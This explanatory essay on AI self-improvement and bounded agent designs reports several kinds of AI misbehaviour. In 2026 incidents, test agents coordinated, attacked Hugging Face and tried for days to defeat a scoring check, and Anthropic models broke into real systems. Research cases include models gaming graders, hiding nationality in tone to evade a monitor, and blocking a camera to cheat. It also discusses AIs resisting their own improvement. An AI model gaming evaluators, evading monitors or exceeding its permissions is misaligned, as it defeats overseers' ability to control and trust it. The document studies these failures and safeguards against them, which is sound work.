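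Whether an AI then improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising that an improved version could be dangerous to it, and making the improved version share its goals. If it can improve itself before it recognises the danger, it may do so without seeing the risk. If it recognises the danger but can't yet control the improved version's goals, it should hold back. Salib thinks the second order is more likely, because roughly human intelligence is enough to see the risk, while people still find alignment (giving an AI the goals one intends) very hard. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

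One reply to Salib's argument is that an AI may find a way to pass its goals on to its successor. The successor could still be dangerous to people, because the goals it inherits might harm them. A simple goal might even be easier to pass on than complicated human values. Proving that a successor is safe is hard, as a later section explains, but an agent may accept less than proof. Many improvements, such as a better launch script or a faster chip, are also unlikely to change an agent's goals, so Salib's argument applies mainly to deeper changes such as retraining.

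Another reply is that the AI may not care about its own survival. The rivalry in Salib's example arises because the objective rewards each AI for its own clips. If the goal is for there to be more clips, a successor with the same goal helps, even if it replaces the original. The original then has to worry about whether the goal survives. Gallow's finding that random desires favour their own preservation supports Salib here. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, Salib's AI has less reason to avoid improving itself, but goal preservation also drops off Bostrom's list.

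An AI that wants to protect its goal may still accept a large risk of losing it in order to improve itself. Suppose it now has a 50 percent chance of achieving the goal. After an improvement, it would have a 90 percent chance if the goal survives and no chance if it doesn't. The improvement is worth trying if the probability that the goal survives is above 50/90, so the AI should accept up to a 44 percent risk of losing it. If its present chance were only 5 percent, it should accept a risk of up to 94 percent. If its present chance were 90 percent and the improvement would raise that to 95, it should accept a risk of only about 5 percent. Salib's caution therefore makes most sense for a system that is already likely to achieve its goal.

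People may also improve the AI regardless of its preferences. Companies already train successors to their models and use AI agents for part of the work. Salib recognises that people could build superintelligent AI without help from AI, and claims only that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts assume. Salib also argues that AIs could cooperate to resist an arms race in self-improvement. Such cooperation would itself be a serious problem if it meant refusing or undermining work that their developers had asked for.

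### What agents did in 2026

Until recently, this debate relied mostly on thought experiments and simple trained systems. In 2026, researchers could read long records of capable agents doing things nobody had asked for. It is harder to tell from these records whether an agent was pursuing something useful for many goals or just continuing its task and ignoring the harm.

The largest case began in July, when OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, some of which had accidentally received tasks with no valid solution. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents began to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

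The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 said they did so partly to get access to the scorer or information about it. Solutions or records of earlier attempts attracted 89, and 66 showed a broader interest in shared computing resources or login details. METR had AI agents sort these reasons and did not have time to check the results closely. The agents taking the test believed that the scorer would examine how they had obtained their answers. They spent days trying to get round this check, but OpenAI's scorer didn't make one.

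This is the clearest 2026 case of a convergent subgoal. Agents with different tasks sought the same information and access, and some reasoned that general capabilities would help their peers. They passed tools and notes to agents that started later, and METR believes that together they reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability could not have reached alone. The group improved itself in the sense that the changes lasted beyond one piece of work, although nobody altered the underlying models. The case also fits the payoff condition, since the impossible tasks left many agents with little to lose and hundreds could share the benefits.

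Some of the agents' behavior fits the usual picture of self-preservation less well. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances in order to learn something useful to the others. One group asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", and the volunteer agreed. In these cases the agents put the common project ahead of their own runs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a capable agent will put its own survival first. METR found no evidence that the agents sought power for its own sake, but its agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances.

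The case also weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give people tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. Thorstad took this as a sign that language models understand morality well enough to avoid extreme readings of a goal. In July many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely changed what they did, so a good answer to a moral question is weak evidence of how an agent will act halfway through a hard task. One agent decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Among the exceptions, one agent dropped a plan to email a researcher after another agent objected on ethical grounds.

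In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been looking for a hidden piece of information in a fictional setting. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The agents worked alone in each incident, and the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

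Anthropic identified two main problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and they kept trying to complete the task even when this could do harm. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the record with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

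These incidents look like careless pursuit of the task. Mythos 5 did look for money at one stage, but only as an ordinary resource subgoal, to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to coordinate with other agents or evade oversight. However, it was assessing its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. This suggests training can reduce the behaviour, although Anthropic is wary of assuming the results carry over to real systems.

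Neither investigation established with certainty how the behaviour had arisen in training. An experiment with OpenAI models gives some evidence about one possible source. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what its developers want behaves the same way as one that does whatever the grader rewards. To tell the two kinds of model apart, the researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and a company leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise.

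A version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version already broke the promise close to 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so most of its gap came from the drop after it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

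Højmark and colleagues expect more training of this kind to strengthen the tendency, because working out what the grader will reward helps a model score well on many different tasks. This form of convergence comes from training and doesn't require the model to reason its way to the subgoal each time. The models may have come to treat the grader's approval as an end in itself, or they may pursue it to protect some other aim. The measurement doesn't show which explanation is right, nor does it show that the models seek power. The o3 versions had no safety training, and the results come from a limited range of tasks, mostly coding.

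A tendency to please the grader would help to explain why agents in July tried so hard to find out how they would be scored, although Højmark and colleagues tested different models. This tendency matters particularly for self-improvement, because which changes a system keeps often depends on the same kind of score. A system that aims for a high score has reason to prefer changes that look good to the evaluator over changes that make it better, and to learn as much as it can about the evaluator.

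## Can a system that accepts any goal still be bounded?

A general agent accepts goals of any kind, but it doesn't have to pursue them without limit. Researchers have proposed designs that leave the choice of goal open and limit something else, such as how good a result the agent aims for, how unusual its actions can be, or how far ahead it looks. Several of these designs give guarantees for a single decision or job. The guarantees are harder to keep when the agent splits its goal into subtasks, because the subtasks can exceed a limit together even if each one stays within it.

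### Aiming for good enough

A maximiser chooses whatever action has the highest expected score. A satisficer accepts any action that reaches a set target. In the training-cost example, a request for the lowest possible bill calls for a maximiser, and a request for a bill of $8 million calls for a satisficer. The satisficer has less reason to keep improving itself, for the reasons given in the previous section.

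In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI risk, describes a satisficer with a target of nine paper clips. It meets this target once it assigns a 90 percent probability to having made ten. This design is better than a maximiser with a capped score, which might count its ten clips over and over to become slightly more certain that it has ten.

A satisficer's weakness is that its target doesn't restrict how it reaches that target. Armstrong points out that a satisficer able to modify itself can reach its target by becoming a maximiser, since a maximiser with the same measure of success should do at least as well. Rewriting itself may even be easier than working out a complicated plan.

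A commenter on the post gives a case in which the satisficer has to change. It needs nine clips on average. If it loses a coin toss, it receives eight. If it wins, it is offered nine, but will get ten if it turns the nine down. A satisficer takes the nine because nine is enough, so before the toss it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 clips, which is below its target. A maximiser would wait for the ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. The satisficer can avoid rewriting itself by committing to a whole strategy before the toss, but that strategy has to include turning down the nine, as a maximiser would.

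The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for most cases. A satisficer is indifferent among all the options that reach its target, so it might choose an ordinary one. But indifference offers little protection, because the satisficer could still become a maximiser or, as other commenters note, build one. The agent in the training example might start ten helper agents and tell each to cut costs as far as possible. When the estimated bill reaches $8 million, the agent stops, but the helpers carry on unless the stopping rule covers them too. Current agents routinely delegate work, so the problem is practical as well as theoretical.

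A satisficer also needs a way to choose among acceptable actions. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes an agent that aims to keep its expected results within a range and uses separate criteria, including safety, to choose among the actions that do so. The agent can track several measures without combining them into one score. The engineer could ask for a bill between $7.5 million and $8 million and a model within one percent of the old quality, and have the agent prefer the plan that changes the fewest of the company's systems. People still have to write the safety criteria, and the agent won't account for any harm those criteria leave out.

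### Staying close to what people would do

A quantilizer limits harm that nobody thought to specify. Jessica Taylor proposed the design while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans experienced engineers would choose and how often they would choose each. It ranks these plans by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by how often the engineers would choose it.

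If engineers choose a plan with probability D, the quantilizer chooses it with probability D/q if it is in the best fraction and never chooses it otherwise. No plan becomes more than 1/q times likelier, so

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution.

Suppose the engineers' plans cause an average of $1,000 of damage that the score doesn't measure. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's plans cause at most $10,000 of such damage on average. This limit holds however capable the system is and however inaccurate the score is. An ordinary maximiser has no such limit, because the highest-scoring plan might be one that people would almost never choose and that does enormous damage.

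The possible harm grows much faster than the benefit. If the scores of the trusted plans follow a bell curve, the trade-off is as follows:

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score above the trusted average | Largest rise in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 standard deviations | 2 times |
| 10% | 1.8 standard deviations | 10 times |
| 1% | 2.7 standard deviations | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 3.4 standard deviations | 1,000 times |

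Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same cap on how much more likely any action can become. *When to use quantilization* explains why the simpler remedy of penalizing unusual actions gives no comparable guarantee. The system may still settle on a single high-scoring action, which might contain all the hidden harm.

Quantilizers partly answer Armstrong's objection that building a maximiser is a good way to satisfice. MIRI notes that it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If trusted people would hardly ever build a maximiser, a quantilizer that samples from their behaviour will hardly ever build one either. This was more reassuring in 2015 than it is now, because engineers now start powerful agents every working day, and a system that samples from their behaviour will often start one too.

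The guarantee also requires hidden effects to be harmful or neutral. Suppose one trusted plan in 1,000 does $1 million of unrecorded damage and another does $1 million of unrecorded good, so the average effect is zero. If the damaging plans score well and the beneficial ones don't, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes the damaging plans ten times likelier and drops the beneficial ones. Its average loss is then $10,000, but the guarantee would have capped it at ten times the trusted average, which is zero. *When to use quantilization* concludes that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. It leaves open whether important real tasks meet the conditions for doing better than imitation.

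### When each subtask has its own limit

Suppose a plan has six subtasks and an agent quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.1. Each choice becomes at most ten times more likely, so a particular combination of six choices can become a million times more likely.

This matters if the six choices are harmful only in combination. One might widen an account's permissions, and another might turn off a noisy log. If engineers make each choice independently in one plan out of 20, all six occur together in one plan out of 64 million. If all six choices are in the best tenth for their subtasks, the agent makes each of them half the time, and the harmful combination occurs in one plan out of 64.

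So the bound has to cover the whole plan. If the agent ranks complete plans and samples from the best tenth, the combination becomes at most ten times as likely, appearing in at most one plan in 6.4 million. This protection considerably reduces the agent's performance. Suppose the scores of the six subtasks are independent and normally distributed, and that they add up to the plan's score. Quantilizing the whole plan at 0.1 then raises the total by only 4.3 standard deviations of a single subtask's score, compared with 10.5 for quantilizing each subtask at 0.1.

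A developer could instead loosen the selection on each subtask until the combined guarantee is the same. With six subtasks, each quantilizer would have to keep the best 68 percent of actions, because 0.68⁶ is about 0.1, and the total would rise by 3.1. With 100 subtasks, each would have to keep nearly 98 percent, which is hardly different from copying people. So the more finely a task is divided, the more separate limits must either weaken the combined guarantee or give up the benefit of selection.

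Limiting the whole plan is also difficult because an agent usually revises its plan as it learns. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions in worlds with a finite number of states, and gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The extension assumes that costs are independent, which the six-choice example shows could easily fail. It is also unclear where a trusted distribution would come from for a long job that no person has done.

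Developers already use a method roughly similar to quantilization called best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N answers and a scorer picks the best. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as it is in the model's usual behaviour, so a small N gives a similar guarantee relative to that behaviour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses what happens as selection on a proxy score gets stronger. In one of the patterns it identifies, the true score improves up to a threshold and then falls.

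If an agent picks the best of N actions at every turn, the theoretical limit multiplies across turns, as it does across the six subtasks. With N = 4, a particular sequence of 20 actions could become about a trillion times more likely. In practice the danger may be much smaller. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) checked 2,300 successful task attempts for cheating, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. A judge found it in only 17, and no setting had significantly more than its baseline. The agents rarely cheated to begin with, so the selector had few bad actions to amplify. The check looked only for cheating, so it doesn't show whether selection assembles other harmful combinations from harmless steps.

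### An agent in a sealed room

Another way to bound a system is to design it so that nothing after a certain time counts toward its goal. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can take on any task and, in the long run, has no reason to seek power in the outside world.

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room. A human operator sits inside, reads the text it produces, types replies and gives it rewards. The agent tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only, and opening the door ends the episode, with zero reward for any steps that remain. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until all the rewards for the episode are final, so taking over the world would not increase its reward.

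This works only if the agent believes it. In the agent's experience, the reward the operator types always equals the number the computer stores. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, the evidence fits both the belief that the typed reward is what counts and the belief that the stored number is. An agent that settles on the second belief might conclude that it could gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory.

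Cohen and colleagues deal with this by giving less initial weight to models of the world that need more memory during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's weight by β, a number below 1. If β is one half, 20 extra cells make the weight about a million times smaller. A model that tracks events outside the room should need more cells than one that treats the outside as frozen until the door opens. As β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

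They also prove that the agent learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor. The agent asks the mentor to take over for an episode when it expects to learn a lot, and asks less and less often as it learns.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. The agent must consider a true model of the world, which would require simulating the entire world, so nobody can build the agent as described. Every sufficiently accurate but harmful model must need more memory than the true one. Nothing may leak from the room, and nobody may tamper with the computer. The safety result also holds only eventually, and there is no fixed number of episodes after which it is guaranteed. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans involving the outside world.

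Even with these assumptions, the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which may not be correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a later episode to ask for the best argument against an earlier proposal. They also consider whether the agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That is a good reply to an open threat, but it doesn't help an operator who carries out a bad plan because it looked good.

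The sealed room is also almost the opposite of how people use agents today. An agent that can't run an experiment, send a message or continue a project next week loses much of its value. Isolation can also fail by accident, as it did in the incidents where Anthropic's models had internet access after being told they didn't.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a method from Google DeepMind, also limits how far ahead an agent is trained to seek reward, but it does not need a sealed room. It addresses a problem with ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits early actions for later rewards. This teaches an agent long strategies, including multi-step ways to cheat that no person would recognise.

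MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on

reward for the step = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be for the rest of the job. An agent trained this way might still learn to fix its launch script, but it would do so because the overseer expected a working script to be useful. The agent would not be rewarded for what the script later made possible. Self-improvement is then limited to changes whose value the overseer can predict.

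Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three experiments. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but far too easy tests, and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model scored lower in training but did better on a separate set of good tests. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve.

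The loan experiment is more striking because the overseer's monitor could not detect the cheating. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than an identical Welsh applicant's, and the monitor almost never penalised it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The same change did not sharply reduce the MONA model's performance, which was about as high as possible without knowing nationality.

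The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for extra reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined released data from a version with a neural network. The agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA.

These results depend on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual result of having a frozen model finish the job. The agent quickly learned to signal nationality to the frozen model through its tone, and the cheating returned. This is a problem for developers because measured outcomes are often easier to obtain and more accurate than forecasts. MONA becomes more like ordinary training as the approval depends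 more on outcomes.

Heath tried training a model to give the approval instead. With the best version, the agent did not cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under perfect approval. The runs were short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure probably reflects too little training. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, because an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either.

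MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. The agent may also learn to mislead the overseer about a step's value. MONA restricts only what training rewards, so a model that has learned in some other way to plan or cheat may still do so. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge. These steps could be very small if the agent is much more capable than people.

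This approach gives up any good strategy that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first took for a blunder. In early 2025, they thought this loss was too great for the systems of the day and recommended better monitoring first. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents spent days trying to defeat a check on their answers, the loss looks easier to justify for long tasks with imperfect scoring.

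### Penalising side effects

An impact penalty makes the agent pay for changing things that its goal doesn't require it to change. The agent maximises

score on the task − λ × impact,

where λ sets how much impact matters. The impact might be the difference between the world after the agent's action and the world if it had done nothing. Before proving the theorems on power described in the previous section, Turner helped to develop a version that measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. That version discourages self-improvement directly, because a more capable agent can achieve more of them.

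The main difficulty is choosing the measure and λ. If λ is too low, the agent ignores the penalty. If it is too high, the agent does nothing, even when people want a large change, such as the eradication of a disease. As in Armstrong's problem, a penalty on the agent's own abilities may also miss a helper that the agent builds.

### Many bounded services

All these designs put the limits inside one agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that general ability could instead come from many AI services that each do a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. Drexler calls the collection Comprehensive AI Services, "comprehensive" because together the services can do anything a general agent could.

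Translation is Drexler's main example. A superhuman translator might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job is still to turn one text into another and stop. That job doesn't require it to gain money or ensure its own survival. If developers also penalise it for computing time and side effects, optimising it more strongly should make it more focused on translation and less suited to other tasks.

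AI development is itself a service, or a group of services. One might suggest designs, another write training code, and another test the results. These services can improve the tools they use, so progress can be recursive and fast even though no single system rewrites itself. Drexler expects stable systems to build other stable systems, which people can test before release. Self-improvement then happens in the research process, and people can add a review wherever one service passes its work to another.

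Drexler was right that companies generally train a model in one process and release a fixed version for use in another, and that agents do more and more of the development work, usually in separate tasks. But the best systems of 2026 are general models rather than narrow specialists. One model can translate, write software and plan an attack on a network, and companies sell it for all sorts of jobs. Its limits come mostly from the harness, including the instructions, permissions and budget, because the model itself could do far more than any one task requires. Development and use have also become less separate, because an agent can rewrite its own harness while it works.

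### Do agents beat tools?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people would not stick to AI tools that only give advice, because agents are more useful. An agent can act without waiting for a person. It can also learn better by choosing which experiments to run, which data to collect and which calculations to give more time.

Waiting for human approval can make a job much slower. If a job has 100 steps that take a minute each, and a person takes 10 minutes to approve each step, the job takes over 18 hours instead of 100 minutes. A company that drops the approvals can do it 11 times as fast. Drexler accepts that the need for speed will push people to hand over tactical decisions, but expects them to keep strategic ones, where quality matters more than speed and a person has time to compare the options.

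The market has so far supported Branwen's view of the demand for agents. This doesn't refute Drexler, whose services include agents with stable, limited tasks. The main question is whether people gain much by giving an agent an open-ended goal instead of a series of limited ones. For a large piece of software or a proof, a series of limited goals seems to work well. Making money or winning a war has no natural stopping point, and Drexler singles out agents that maximise money as an especially difficult problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also favours building advanced systems from bounded tools. Some people may still want to build unbounded ones, as the paper recognises, and a bounded design can't do much to stop them.

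### Bounded parts, unbounded whole

Drexler concedes that services could combine into a full agent, either because someone builds one from them or because their interactions produce one unintentionally. This could happen without any service exceeding its own limit. Suppose each job can spend $100 and start two more jobs with $100 each. After ten further rounds, there have been 2,047 jobs with a total budget of $204,700, and the number of new jobs doubles each round.

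This is another form of the six-subtask problem, and it has a similar remedy. If the first job gets $100, and every job has to use its own budget to pay for the jobs it starts, the whole tree can never spend more than $100. A shared time limit works the same way. Such limits are useful because they don't require anyone to predict what the jobs will do, and no general method can always predict whether a program will stay within bounds, as a later section explains. But they only work if every job goes through the same meter, and an agent that finds a password for another company's computers can use computing power that the meter doesn't record.

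A system's memory is harder to limit than its spending. If jobs can leave notes for later jobs, together they can pursue an aim for much longer than any one of them runs. In the July attack, each agent's task was limited, but their shared project outlasted many of the agents.

The 2026 system most like Drexler's model may be the team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem under one lead agent. Its helpers had small, precise tasks, and the work had a definite end. But they were general agents with a shared database, so the structure of the job bounded them more than their abilities did. Anthropic's multi-agent research product has a similar structure. The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem also had a definite goal, but its agents shared so much that they are harder to describe as separate services.

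### What each design limits

The designs limit different things, so a developer can combine them. For example, a team of services could share a budget and use models trained with MONA.

| Design | Kind of bound | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | Task: it has a target at which to stop | Any gain beyond the target |
| Quantilizer | Capability, in effect: its results stay within reach of the trusted distribution | New strategies that people would almost never choose |
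| Agent in a sealed room | Task and resources: text answers within one episode | Direct action and long projects. The full design is also impossible to run |
| MONA | Capability, in part: training rewards only steps whose value the overseer can foresee | Good strategies that the overseer can't foresee |
| Impact penalty | Task: it limits the means as well as the result | Large changes, including beneficial ones |
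| Comprehensive AI Services | Task and resources, for each service | Time for handovers and reviews, and some freedom to pursue open-ended goals |

The capability bounds in the table are indirect. A quantilizer built on the plans of better engineers would perform better, and a MONA agent could learn more from a more capable overseer. None of the designs directly limits how fast a system changes, so a system could satisfy any of them today and be very different next month. That limit has to come from the gate that determines which changes the system keeps.

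## What does self-improvement within fixed limits look like in practice?

In most self-improving systems so far, people choose which part may change and supply the evaluator that scores the changes. The system proposes changes, tests them and builds on the ones that score well. Some systems have improved a great deal this way, but the gains tend to slow, often because the evaluator no longer reliably identifies improvements.

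### What improves, and who checks it

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted the field by what a system improves and by who validates the change, with validators ranging from a person to the system alone.

The survey has four categories for what improves. In 393 papers, the system gets better while in use, for example by revising its answers or editing its harness. In 340, it generates data or rewards to train its own model. Another 318 are about improving the evaluator, and 139 are about automating AI research itself. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

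Nearly all this work is bounded in Chen and colleagues' sense, because the evaluator is fixed and external. The line between bounded and open-ended improvement is not sharp, since a system can rewrite its method of improvement while its evaluator stays the same. Almost three-quarters of the papers date from 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test their findings. The evidence also covers AI companies' practice only where the companies publish it.

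### Why gains follow the evaluator

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far people can trust them:

| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker such as Lean | It covers only what people can state precisely |
| Execution feedback | Test suites, compilers, benchmarks | Code can pass every test and still be wrong |
| Learned judge | A model that grades answers | It is only as good as its own judgement, and a system can learn to please it |
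| Intrinsic signal | A model's confidence in its own answer | It is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game |

They observe that the best-demonstrated improvements come from systems near the top of this ranking, but they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

Simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect the pattern. Suppose a system proposes N changes, their true scores follow a bell curve, and the gate keeps the change with the highest proxy score. If the two scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the expected gain in the true score is

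ρ × m(N) standard deviations,

where m(N) is the average value of the best of N random draws. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A perfect evaluator that chooses among 10 changes therefore gains 1.54. An evaluator with a correlation of one half gains 1.62 when it chooses among 1,000, which is barely more for a hundred times the work. If the correlation is zero, no number of proposals helps.

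A study in the survey tested bottom-ranked models from three companies. The models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without any outside check, and the amount that changed between revisions fell by 55 percent. They were mostly rewording their existing answers. A single verification step in the third round was enough to make the revisions larger again.

### Small changes that can be undone

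*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel et al., 2013), which predates large language models, describes an early design for a machine that starts from a small "seed", models itself and its surroundings, and keeps improving after it leaves the lab "within the boundaries imposed by its designers". In a later talk with the same title, team member Bas Steunebrink (2017) proposed three kinds of bound: the system's tasks, ethical rules that apply across all tasks, and the limits of its resources and knowledge.

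Steunebrink also said that changes should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The agent in the training-cost example might add a rule for choosing experiments alongside its old ones, use it provisionally, record how the experiments turn out, and drop the rule if they go badly. It would not have to prove beforehand that the rule was an improvement. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), which introduced this approach, objects that researchers usually ask whether an agent can prove a change is good and neglect where good candidates come from.

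These are sensible rules, and ordinary software tools now make several of them easy to follow. But rating a change afterwards helps only if any harm it causes shows up in the ratings and can be undone. Removing a bad rule does not recall an email the agent has already sent. Steunebrink also expected the bounds to change over time, and thought that an AI much more powerful than people would have to control itself. The ethical bound would then depend on what people had managed to teach the AI by then.

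### An agent that edits its own harness

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) put a similar idea into practice with language models. The system is partly named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of a proof.

The process starts with one coding agent that has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the records of its test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then tries a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code. The language model inside the agents never changes, and the agents cannot alter the archive, the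 rule for picking parents or the tests.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, up from 20 percent at the start. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools, learned to make several attempts and pick the best, and started to take earlier attempts into account. Much of the improvement carried over to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19 percent with the original harness and 59.5 percent with the evolved one.

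There is some evidence that the improvement was recursive. When the original agent made all the changes, the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. The archive also mattered, because the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through a version that scored lower than its parent. A system that kept only versions that scored higher than their parents would have ended that line at the first drop.

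The Polyglot results also show that proxy scores can overstate improvement. The score rose by 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks used to select agents but by 16.5 on the full benchmark, so about a third of the apparent gain was specific to the selection tasks. The SWE-bench figure may also be somewhat too high, because it comes from tasks that helped to select the agents.

Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the result still fell short of the best commercial agents of the time. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would bring further improvement. Later systems search more efficiently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task.

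### An agent that edits its method of improvement

One hand-written part of the Darwin Gödel Machine is the step that turns test records into an instruction for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that step into the code the agent can edit. The model and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for picking parents in the main experiments.

The new system did about as well as the original on coding, and much better on two other jobs: predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. Its accuracy on new papers rose from zero to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for a human-designed reviewer. The zero is misleading, because the first agent's only failure was not putting its answers in the required format. When people adapted the original system to each job by hand, it reached 59 percent on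 new papers, and the difference from 71 percent was not statistically significant.

Another experiment tested the ability to improve. The researchers took improvers that had developed on papers and robots, froze them, and had them build agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Starting from scratch, the original improver made no progress in a typical run of 50 attempts. The evolved improvers made substantial progress, and nearly all the benefit came from the improvers rather than the task code that came with them. While evolving, they had built themselves a lasting memory and a way to track performance.

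This is evidence that a system got better at improving, but not that its improvement accelerated or could continue without limit. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown neither, and cite their fixed models, tasks and evaluation as reasons for caution.

### Algorithms that speed up AI development

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for finding algorithms, improves programs instead of agents. A user writes a starting program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and supplies a function that scores the result (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Gemini models then propose edits. AlphaEvolve runs each edited program, stores it with its score, and bases further edits on the better programs.

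AlphaEvolve discovered a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. It also sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so the system helped to make its own successor slightly faster to train.

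The 23 percent speedup cut total training time by only 1 percent, which shows why such gains level off. If the new code runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes 19 percent less time. To save 1 percent overall, the original code must have accounted for about 5 percent of the training time. Even an instantaneous version would have saved only that 5 percent, so further progress has to come from other parts of the process.

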